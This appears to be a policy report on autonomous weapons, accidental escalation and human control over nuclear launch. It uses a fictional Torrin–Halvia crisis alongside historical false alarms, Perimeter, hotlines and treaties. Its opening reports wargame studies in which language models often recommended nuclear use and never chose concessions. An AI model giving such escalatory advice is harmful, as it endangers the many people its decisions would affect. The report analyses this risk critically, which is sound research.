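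At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider but still limited nuclear campaign in the other, and the program's accident rule raised each to all-out war. These two wars are weak evidence of a spiral, since the rule produced the last step and no opponent had to misread anything. They do illustrate that an accident is more dangerous when a player is already close to all-out war.

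The models sometimes reduced their aggression, but none chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. This is worrying for a crisis that begins with a mistake, because the side at fault may have to apologise or withdraw its forces to end it.

The design of the games may explain part of this. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The players set their own aims and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war even after one side received extra nuclear weapons, and began using nuclear weapons only when the organisers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. Their result is still a good reason not to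 treat Payne's 95 per cent as a fixed property of the models.

The largest study is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In its 76 escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five actions, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, and nearly all of these were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers.

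The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, changing only the order of the options, and a model gave the same answer all five times for just 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. A minister in Torrin who asks a model once may get advice that would have been different if the options had been listed in another order or the minister had represented another country.

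Machines have an apparent advantage over people because they do not panic or become exhausted. Lin-Greenberg notes that people who feel angry after an attack tend to take more risks. But fear can restrain people. Payne suggests that intense fear shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and that models reason about nuclear war without that fear.

### How governments have behaved

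Real governments have often been more cautious than players in wargames. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without authorisation from Moscow, killing its pilot. President Kennedy did not retaliate, though he said the United States should attack the missile sites if they fired on more aircraft. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing all 31 people on board. The United States sent a large force to the region but launched no strikes, whereas all three of Lin-Greenberg's wargame teams proposed strikes after four deaths.

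Outside the games, states have also responded differently to attacks on crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg told Military Times (2019) that when Iran reportedly fired at an American Predator in 2012, the United States sent diplomatic notes and began escorting its drones with fighters. After Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if anyone had been on board.

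These shootings were mostly deliberate, so they show more about how governments respond to losses than to errors. Accidents have usually ended peacefully as well. For example, Pakistan did not retaliate when India's BrahMos missile landed on its territory in 2022, though that missile killed nobody.

The record of past accidents is reassuring but too short to prove that the risk is low. If ten accidents between hostile states each carried a 1 in 4 risk of escalation, all ten would still end peacefully about 6 per cent of the time. In the real cases, officials also had hours or days to think, and automatic return fire would take that time away.

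A crisis can also lead to further mistakes. Iran and the United States avoided a wider war in January 2020, but the Iranian crew that shot down Flight PS752 was on alert because of the confrontation between the two countries.

A wargame can change the type of aircraft while holding everything else constant, which never happens in historical cases, and the players' discussions reveal their reasons. But players face no real consequences, and Lin-Greenberg's players were military planners whose proposals a president could reject. Historical cases show what leaders did when lives were at stake, but there are few of them, and none in which two states' autonomous weapons fought each other. The studies of language models are even further from real decisions, since they show what advice a leader might receive but not whether the leader would follow it.

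### The hour after the coastal shooting

Torrin's aircraft had nine people on board, so the case resembles the version of Lin-Greenberg's game in which every team proposed strikes. If the aircraft had been a drone, Torrin would probably have protested and sent an escort with the next one. The existing crisis makes matters worse because it gives Torrin reason to think a deliberate attack is likely. Its leaders will also want to respond before they know whether anyone in Halvia ordered the attack.

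The most immediate danger may be that the battery shoots down a rescue aircraft too. Torrin will want to look for survivors, and two of the three teams that lost a crew in the wargame sent forces to recover the bodies. A rescue aircraft would fly low and towards the coast, much as the patrol aircraft did, so if the battery is still in automatic mode, the same software may class it as an attacker. Torrin could easily accept one shooting as an error, but a second in the same place would look deliberate.

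Colonel Renn should therefore take the battery out of automatic mode as soon as anyone suspects a mistake. But that is when Halvia has most reason to expect a reprisal, and so to want a fast defence. Renn could compromise by limiting automatic mode to objects flying faster than any rescue aircraft can. The battery would still protect the coast against fast missiles, but Sergeant Aro would have to approve any shot at something slower.

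Suppose Torrin destroys the battery anyway and intends to stop there. If a person has to approve Halvia's next launch, Halvia's ministers can consider whether the strike was a limited response to the shooting. If Halvia has programmed its other batteries to fire back at any launcher that attacks the coast, they may hit Torrin's forces within a minute. Torrin would then have to decide whether Halvia had rejected its attempt to limit the fighting, even though nobody in Halvia had considered it yet.

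## Convincing the other side that a launch was an accident

Halvia's ministers may learn within minutes that nobody ordered an attack on the patrol aircraft. If they tell Torrin it was an accident, Torrin's ministers have to decide whether to believe them, knowing that a government that had attacked on purpose might say the same thing.

How Halvia handles mistakes at home affects whether other governments believe it. A military that records what its weapons do and investigates errors openly can explain a launch sooner, and other governments can judge that explanation by how honest its earlier ones were. But if crews expect to lose their careers over any error, they may conceal one in the first hours, when Torrin most needs to hear about it. Government lawyers may add to the delay by advising ministers to admit nothing until they know what Halvia might owe.

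### What prompt notice is worth

Suppose Torrin initially puts the chance that the launch was deliberate at 20 per cent. It also believes that governments send prompt notice, with some evidence, after 80 per cent of accidents and 30 per cent of deliberate attacks. These figures are only illustrative. Out of 1,000 such launches, 200 would be deliberate, and notice would follow 60 of them. The other 800 would be accidents, and notice would follow 640. If Halvia sends notice, the chance that it attacked on purpose is therefore

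60 / (60 + 640) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 per cent. Silence would follow 140 of the deliberate launches and 160 of the accidents, so if Halvia says nothing, the chance is

140 / (140 + 160) ≈ 0.47

or about 47 per cent. An innocent government that waits until it has all the facts can more than double its neighbour's suspicion.

Notice reassures Torrin only because attackers are less likely to send it. Autonomy might change that by making denial easier, since a government could attack on purpose and blame the software. Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), warned that a country under fire from an autonomous system may not know whether the attack is a signal from the other side's leaders or an accident, though they added that human forces can create the same doubt. The table shows what happens if attackers send notice more often and everything else stays the same.

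| Attackers who send notice | Chance of intent after notice | Chance of intent after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 47% |
| 60% | 16% | 33% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% |

The more often attackers blame their software for a deliberate launch, the less convincing that excuse becomes. Once attackers send notice of an accident as often as innocent governments do, the notice gives a rival no evidence that the launch was accidental, and an innocent government loses its quickest way of reassuring that rival.

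Autonomous weapons might make real accidents more common, which would make an excuse without evidence more believable, even from a liar. If Torrin initially puts the chance that the launch was intentional at 10 per cent instead of 20, notice of an accident lowers it to about 8 per cent, even when 60 per cent of attackers send such notice. But an automatic battery can record its radar data, software version and operating mode, whereas a gunner's mistaken belief may leave no record. If Torrin knows that Halvia has such records, Halvia will look worse for refusing to show them.

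### Evidence that is costly to fake

Ordinary notice does little in a severe crisis. If Torrin thinks a deliberate attack is ten times as likely as a mistake, notice lowers its estimate of the chance that the launch was deliberate only from 91 to 79 per cent. If Halvia instead provides evidence that governments offer after 60 per cent of accidents but only 2 per cent of deliberate attacks, the estimate falls to 25 per cent. Evidence can be this strong only if an attacker would lose a great deal by faking it, and an innocent government usually has to reveal some of its secrets to provide it.

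A tamper-evident log is a record that nobody can alter without others noticing. The battery's computer would calculate a short code, called a hash, from everything it had recorded, and changing a single entry would change the code. Every few minutes, Halvia would send the latest code to a neutral country, which could not work out the contents of the log from it. After the shooting, Halvia would show Torrin the log, and Torrin would calculate the code itself and compare it with the one the neutral country had received. Halvia would have to set this up before any accident, because a code first sent afterwards would not rule out that Halvia had forged the log before sending it.

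Such a log would provide some of the traceability that the ICRC wanted in the UN text. It would show that the battery was in automatic mode and that the software classed the aircraft as hostile, but not why Colonel Renn chose that mode or whether someone had deliberately written the software to make this mistake. It would also reveal the radar's range and what the software looks for, which could help Torrin evade or deceive the battery. Halvia could reveal less by showing only a few minutes of the log, or by letting neutral experts examine it.

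A joint inquiry lets the victim's investigators ask their own questions, so lying is riskier than in a published report. But it also gives foreign officers a close look at the launcher, its crew and its manuals. India refused a joint inquiry after one of its BrahMos missiles landed in Pakistan in 2022.

Iraq went further in 1987, after one of its aircraft hit the American frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. It apologised, said the pilot had mistaken the ship for an Iranian target, and received American investigators in Baghdad, but did not let them question the pilot. It later agreed to pay the families about $27 million. Even without the pilot's testimony, the United States accepted that the attack was a mistake. It leaned towards Iraq in the Iran-Iraq War, so it had little reason to expect a deliberate attack. Halvia could not count on as much goodwill from Torrin.

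Punishing officers is weaker evidence that a launch was an accident than it seems, because a government that attacked on purpose could punish a few officers to hide it. The Pakistani analyst Kazmi thinks India did this in 2022, perhaps after launching the missile to test how Pakistan would react. Her main argument is that one of the dismissed officers called the missile a "live weapon", but crews can fire live weapons by accident. An open trial, which India avoided to protect military secrets, would be more convincing because the accused would have a strong reason to reveal any order from above.

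Paying compensation reveals fewer secrets than the other ways of showing that a launch was an accident, but a government that attacked deliberately might also be willing to pay if it had destroyed something valuable. Payment is also weaker evidence of sincerity if strict liability requires it anyway.

Withdrawing the weapon is often the best evidence of an accident available on the first night, because an attacker planning a second strike would need it. But the other side has to be able to see the withdrawal. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study of uncrewed aircraft and vessels, notes that a rival can check where they are and how they move, but not whether they are under remote control or which rules of engagement they follow. By the same reasoning, Torrin could not confirm that Halvia had taken its battery out of automatic mode, but it could detect that the radar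 had stopped transmitting or that the launchers had moved inland. Either change would also reveal a gap in Halvia's defences to Torrin.

### Hotlines and accident agreements

An inquiry takes months and a trial may take years, so in the first hour Torrin may have only a message to judge by. It helps if both governments have already agreed who will call whom. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. They later added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which can send messages unrelated to any treaty. Staff test the line with human contact every two hours (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*). A hotline can deliver a message before the other side retaliates, though it cannot prove that the message is true.

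Four agreements between nuclear rivals set out what each side must report or avoid.

| Agreement | Main duties | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | Report at once any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk nuclear war | Accidents with conventional weapons |
| US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Avoid collisions and mock attacks; exchange information about incidents; meet every year | Weapons on land; any limit on the weapons that ships carry |
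| India–Pakistan missile test agreement, 2005 | Give at least three days' notice before the launch window for a surface-to-surface ballistic missile test | Cruise missiles, surface-to-air missiles and all unplanned launches |
| India–Pakistan nuclear accidents agreement, 2007 | Report at once any nuclear weapon accident that risks fallout across the border or nuclear war | Conventional weapons; accidents in civil nuclear programmes |

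None of these agreements would clearly have covered a conventional missile from a coastal battery. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971) comes closest. Each side must tell the other if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects and this could create a risk of nuclear war. A stray conventional missile might qualify if it looked like the start of a nuclear attack. The agreement also requires the owner of a nuclear weapon involved in an accident to try to make it harmless or destroy it.

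The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement deals with behaviour that could cause a shooting. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (Raynova, 2016) lists a ban on aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Naval attachés pass on information about incidents, so the two navies can discuss them without involving their leaders. According to the Federation of American Scientists, US Navy secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman was judging his own navy's work, but the two countries were on poor terms by then, so warmer relations probably don't explain the whole improvement. Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ones in 1988 despite the agreement.

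According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the negotiators of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement settled on general rules of conduct instead of minimum distances. A captain can judge what distance is safe, but a programmer has to give an autonomous ship a more exact rule, so copying the agreement's wording would not be enough.

India and Pakistan's 2005 agreement sets precise rules for missile tests but covers only ballistic missiles. The *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires test sites and flight paths to be at least 40 kilometres from the border and planned impact areas at least 75 kilometres away. It also makes the notices confidential. *India, Pakistan Sign Missile Notification Pact*, in Arms Control Today, reports that India tested two surface-to-air missiles, which the agreement does not cover,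 on the day of the signing. A Pakistani official said the agreement's limits reflected reservations on both sides.

Neither agreement clearly applied to the BrahMos, a cruise missile that carried no warhead. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) argues for adding cruise missiles to the 2005 agreement, but accepts that this would not have prevented the launch. An accidental launch cannot be announced three days ahead. But if both countries had been announcing every cruise missile test, Pakistan could have ruled out a test because it had received no notice.

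The Stimson Center's stronger point is that the two foreign secretaries had a hotline, and a call from India on the day of the launch could have weakened the argument that the launch was deliberate. The *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, names that hotline as a channel for urgent messages, but only about nuclear accidents. The agreement lasts five years at a time. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced the latest known extension, which ran until 2022, in *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017).

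### The proposed autonomous incidents agreement

In their CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for weapons and vehicles in the air and at sea. It would set rules for how autonomous systems behave near foreign forces, and militaries would share information about where they planned to use these systems. Officers on both sides would discuss incidents, possibly over a hotline while they were still happening. States could also mark autonomous systems or keep them out of disputed areas.

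The proposal draws on the Incidents at Sea agreement and the much older law of prize, which governed how warships and privateers could treat other ships in wartime. Captains far from home made their own decisions, so states agreed in advance on what captains could do. Similarly, other states cannot see an autonomous system's code, but they can see whether the system follows agreed rules. One possible rule is that the system never fires first. If Halvia and Torrin had both accepted that rule, Torrin's pilots could have expected the battery to hold its fire. If the battery fired first anyway, Torrin would at least have known that something was wrong, though not whether the cause was a fault or an order.

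Never firing first would also make the battery useless against the surprise attack that Renn feared, since it could not fire until Halvia was under attack. States have abandoned such rules before when following them became too dangerous. In the First World War, submarines had to surface and expose themselves to attack to follow prize law, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. The weakness of markings is that a state can paint false ones.

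The 2024 CNAS study raises further objections. China and the United States already have agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, but dangerous encounters have continued. Breaking such an agreement during a crisis could even give the other side a reason to escalate. China also tends to treat military hotlines as a reward for good relations, although they are most useful when relations are bad. The study tested its ideas in a simulated crisis and warned that one or both sides might set such measures aside in a real one. It still recommends them because they could prevent some crises from starting. It also proposes a way for an uncrewed system to signal that its operators have lost control of it. Such a signal would be useful evidence of an accident if it came before the incident, but an attacker could send it too.

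The proposal has received little study relative to its potential importance. The charity Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study its feasibility. At a workshop that followed, one participant thought people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all the time before, according to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. Horowitz renewed the proposal in March 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggesting it could build on existing US-China talks about incidents at sea.

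### Official steps in 2025 and 2026

Governments have taken some steps towards better communication, but these steps have not produced an autonomous incidents agreement. In September 2025 a commission of experts recommended a permanent international dialogue on military AI. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that only 35 of 85 countries then signed the declaration that drew on the commission's work, and that neither the United States nor China did.

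After a summit in Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither arrangement includes a way to check what the other side says. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that the dialogue and incident channel lack any means of verification or enforcement, and therefore sees them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

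According to the American statement, the channel is for "SI incidents", where SI means super intelligence, and it is unclear whether a missile battery's mistake would count. The military memorandum looks more relevant to an accidental launch, but China's one-page statement gave few details.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November that people should remain involved in major military decisions made by AI, but did not explain how this would work. This promise could make it more embarrassing for either government to attack on purpose and blame its software. It could also discourage a government from honestly reporting a serious software error, because doing so might mean admitting that it had broken the promise.

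## Human control over nuclear launch

A government warned of a nuclear attack may have to decide whether to retaliate before the other side can explain that the warning is false. A missile fired from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take 10 to 15. As far as is publicly known, no country lets a machine order a launch in peacetime. But the people who give that order would depend on machines for nearly all their information about the attack.

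### From warning to launch

The American procedure is the best documented. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within about a minute, and radars pick up the missile minutes later, once it has risen above their horizon. Officers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, report how confident they are that the attack is real. Senior commanders then brief the president by telephone on options that planners have prepared. The president alone decides, and proves their identity with a code from a card. A command centre sends the order to the launch crews, who check that it is authentic and turn their keys.

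Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who studied these procedures for decades, thought the briefing might last only 30 seconds. He estimated that missiles could leave their silos about five minutes after the order, and submarines could fire after about fifteen. If incoming missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, the president would have 8 minutes to decide, assuming that detection, assessment and the call take 12 minutes, the launch takes 5, and commanders want the silos empty 5 minutes before the first warheads land. If the missiles come from a submarine and take only 12 minutes to arrive, the president would have no time to decide.

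This deadline applies only if the president wants to launch the silo-based missiles before the enemy can destroy them. Submarines at sea would probably survive, so the president could wait to see whether anything explodes. The United States keeps the option of launching on warning, but the president does not have to use it.

Software could take over more of the work at any of four stages:

| Stage | Present American practice | Fuller automation |
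|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sensors and computers track missiles; officers judge whether the attack is real | Software declares an attack without that judgement |
| Advice | Commanders present options that planners have prepared | Software recommends an option |
| Authorisation | The president decides | Software issues a valid order when certain conditions are met |
| Firing | Crews check the order and turn keys | Missiles launch on receiving the order |

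People usually fear automated authorisation, because it would take the decision away from the president. Automated firing would leave the decision with the president but remove the crews, who could refuse an order or notice something wrong with it. Automated detection and advice could determine what the president believes when deciding, although they look the least alarming.

### What the safeguards can stop

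Most safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launch check who is giving the order but do little to check whether the reason for the order is true.

- Coded locks keep a weapon from arming or launching without a code that its crew does not normally have. They can stop a thief or a rogue officer, but a valid order supplies the code. Locks also depend on how people use them. Blair said the US Air Force had long set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, which the Air Force denied. Britain's submarine-launched missiles have no such lock, so the Royal Navy relies on its crews.
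- Two-person rules require at least two people to act together. In a Minuteman squadron, two separate crews normally have to send the launch command, and another crew can block it. This protects against one person's madness or mistake, but both people may obey the same mistaken order. The rule also stops short of the president, who needs nobody's consent.
- Separate sensors are the only one of these safeguards that tests the warning. A satellite may mistake sunlight for a rocket engine, but a radar will not make the same error.

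Separate sensors help prevent false alarms only if their errors are independent. If satellites and radars each gave a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000, independently, both would do so together on 1 night in a million. If they also shared software with a fault that made both report an attack on 1 night in 100,000, they would give false alarms together about eleven times as often.

### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

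On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces showed a large Soviet missile attack. A test scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president on board. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, found that none had detected any missiles, and concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false. The Air Force later built a testing facility separate from the live system.

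On 3 June 1980 the screens at the bomber and missile headquarters showed 2 missiles coming from submarines, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The cause was a faulty 46-cent computer chip. To test its lines, NORAD continually sent messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Officers became suspicious because the numbers kept changing and did not match those at the Pentagon. The sensors had detected nothing. The fault recurred three days later.

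Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that President Carter's national security adviser was about to wake the president during one of these alarms when he learned in a last call that the alarm was false. Gates dated this to 1979, but he described a call at three in the morning, which fits 1980 better.

Both times, people could overrule the display because they had another way to reach the sensor data.

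### How much the Petrov case proves

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet centre that monitored early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

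Petrov later gave several reasons for treating the alarm as false. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. He knew the system was new and did not trust it. The specialists who watched the satellite's images could not see a missile, and the radars did not confirm one. He also described a gut feeling, and put the odds that the alarm was real at about fifty-fifty.

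Petrov's job was to report, and the decision to launch belonged to others, though people often say he prevented a nuclear war. In 2006 the Russian government stated that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have considered using nuclear weapons on data from a single system. Russia had an interest in making its procedures sound safe, however, and Blair thought the episode was the closest the two countries had come to accidental nuclear war. It is impossible to know what Soviet leaders would have done if Petrov had reported an attack and then waited with them for radar data.

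The case shows that a person can use knowledge the software lacks, since Petrov knew something about American strategy and about how his equipment had gone into service. But people may not do this reliably. Petrov thought some of his colleagues, whose training was more purely military, would have reported an attack. His main argument, that a real attack would involve many more than five missiles, would also have misled him in 1979, when the screens showed a large false attack. And a designer could give software the rule that five missiles are probably an error, although an enemy who knew the rule might then attack with five.

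His distrust of the system may be the hardest part to repeat. An officer who has watched a better system work without error for ten years will have less reason to doubt it and more reason to fear being the person who ignored a real attack.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union worried that an American strike might kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, so it built Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", which entered service in 1985. If ordinary communications failed, rockets would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

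Perimeter was probably not fully automatic. The most detailed account comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems. He said the leadership first had to activate the system, normally in a crisis. The system then checked whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and whether contact with the General Staff had been lost. If all these conditions held, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could launch the command rockets. According to Yarynich, the Soviet leadership considered a version without the officers and rejected it.

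The command rockets certainly existed, since the Soviet Union tested them, and in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed that Perimeter was still on duty. The evidence for the role of the people in the bunker comes mostly from the recollections of Yarynich and a few other insiders. Nobody outside Russia can check whether later upgrades changed that role.

Even on Yarynich's account, the officers would have had little information on which to base a decision. They would have known that the system was active, that there had been explosions and that nothing was coming from Moscow. Their position would have been a little like Sergeant Aro's, except that nothing would happen unless they acted.

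### Promises to keep people in control

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but the promises cover different stages of a launch.

| Commitment | What people are to control | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision | A later administration can replace it |
| Britain and France | The same actions, for their own decisions | A statement of policy |
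| US–China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Omits warning and advice; no verification |
| US defence authorisation act, fiscal year 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision, through positive human actions | States a policy; contains no penalty |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Not binding |

Presidents Biden and Xi made the 2024 statement in Lima. It would allow software to detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response, as long as a person then decided. The British and French pledge, as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". "Informing" presumably includes warning of an attack, so this pledge is much broader, although a government could still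 argue about which actions are critical.

The American act makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks on whether an order is authentic. A 2023 bill would have gone further by denying funding to any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

Mexico proposed resolution 80/23, which the Arms Control Association describes as the General Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command. It "demands" human control and oversight of these systems and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that the systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution also covers risks other than autonomous launch, including shorter response times, hallucinations and automation bias.

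The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to its voting record. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state opposed it or abstained. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists eight opponents at the earlier committee stage, including the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China was not among them, but it did not support the resolution either.

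Britain and France opposed the measure although their own pledge covers much of the same ground. A government can keep a promise about its own weapons while opposing an Assembly demand that it do so. The two countries did not object to all UN work on military AI, since neither was among the five opponents of the 2026 exchange of views, which the Assembly approved with 167 votes in favour, according to the United Nations.

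These votes did not cancel the earlier promises. The promise that Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen in November 2026 is consistent with the 2024 statement, though vaguer. Russia's position is less clear, because the resolution cites pledges by the United States, China, Britain and France but none by Russia or the other four nuclear-armed states. North Korea's position is the most worrying, because a law it passed in 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. This could mean that a machine would launch the strike, or just that officers have standing orders to do so.

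In June 2026, states exchanged views at the first UN meeting on military AI in general (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). Resolution 80/23 had put AI in nuclear command on the General Assembly's agenda for that autumn. In November, Mexico's foreign minister said Mexico was still pressing for people always to make decisions involving weapons of mass destruction, according to Luna (2026), *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*. On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned about AI in early-warning systems as well as in command. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

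*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments, which seems fair. Its most useful request is for states to publish how they keep people in control, because a rival can learn very little from a bare promise.

### The case for more automation

In 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States might need its own "dead hand", a system that was sure to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Faster and stealthier missiles were shortening the time between warning and impact, and Lowther and McGiffin feared that an enemy might hope to destroy the command system before a president could respond. They argued that guaranteed retaliation would remove that hope.

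Yarynich defended Perimeter on different grounds, arguing that a leader who fears losing the ability to retaliate has a reason to launch on the first warning. If retaliation is certain even after the leader's death, the leader can wait to find out whether the warning is false. The argument is serious, but it supports only a system that acts after nuclear explosions have occurred, because software that launched on a warning would remove the delay that Yarynich valued.

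Submarines can provide the same reassurance without automation. Britain's prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A crew that opens the letter can spend hours establishing what has happened. A country has a stronger case for a system like Perimeter if it lacks submarines that can hide reliably, though it could also disperse its missiles or delegate authority to officers in several places.

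Automatic retaliation also has to work almost perfectly for a very long time. If nine countries each ran a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistaken launch per year, the chance of at least one over 50 years would be

1 − 0.9999⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 0.044

or about 4 per cent. Engineers would have trouble showing that the true figure was even that low, because they cannot test the system in a real nuclear war. Such a system would also be hard to stop if the two sides agreed to a ceasefire after the first explosions. And it deters only enemies who know about it, whereas the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

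The case for AI is stronger in detection. Software that distinguished sunlight from rocket engines more accurately could have prevented the false alarm of 1983, and a faster assessment would give the president more time to decide. The benefit depends on whether officers can still look at the satellite and radar data separately. If one program combines all the data into a single estimate, such as a 97 per cent chance of an attack, it may be right more often than earlier systems, but an officer who doubts the estimate will have nothing to compare it with.

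### Who would answer for a launch on a false warning

A president who orders a launch because of a false warning meets the usual description of human control, since a person made the decision. But Horowitz and Scharre's example of someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on also applies. If the president sees only a confident assessment and a list of attacks, and has eight minutes to decide, the decision may add little to the software's output. It is still more than a formality, because the president can wait and the person in the example cannot.

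The option of waiting for an explosion before retaliating is the strongest reason for holding the president responsible. Presidents can know that warning systems have failed before, and a president with submarines at sea can still retaliate after an explosion. Launching on a warning alone would therefore risk millions of lives to save the missiles in the silos. A leader who would lose the whole arsenal within minutes has a better excuse for not waiting.

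Others would share the blame if they had made waiting seem impossible. These might include a general who described the warning as certain, engineers who hid a known fault, and earlier governments that built forces that could only be launched early. The launch crews would deserve the least blame. Service members must refuse clearly unlawful orders, but the coded message does not include the president's reason for launching, so they cannot discover that the attack is imaginary.

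A nuclear launch on a false warning differs legally from a mistaken engagement, because the missiles would hit the targets the president intended and the mistake would be about the need for self-defence. The state would almost certainly have used force unlawfully, since the International Court of Justice treats necessity as an objective test. In 1996 the court advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to IHL, but it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case in which a state's survival was at stake. After a false warning, the state's survival would not have been at stake, even if its leader believed it was.

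Convicting the leader would be harder. An honest belief that missiles were on their way might defeat a charge of starting the war, but not a charge of deliberately targeting civilians, which is a crime regardless of who attacked first. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the International Criminal Court. American courts would probably not try a former president for such an order either, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that presidents have absolute immunity when exercising their core constitutional powers.

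There might also be no functioning court left to hear the case. Miller's proposal to assign specific duties in advance is therefore even more important here. One official could certify that officers can check the warning software against separate sensor data, and another could confirm that the president has practised deciding to wait.
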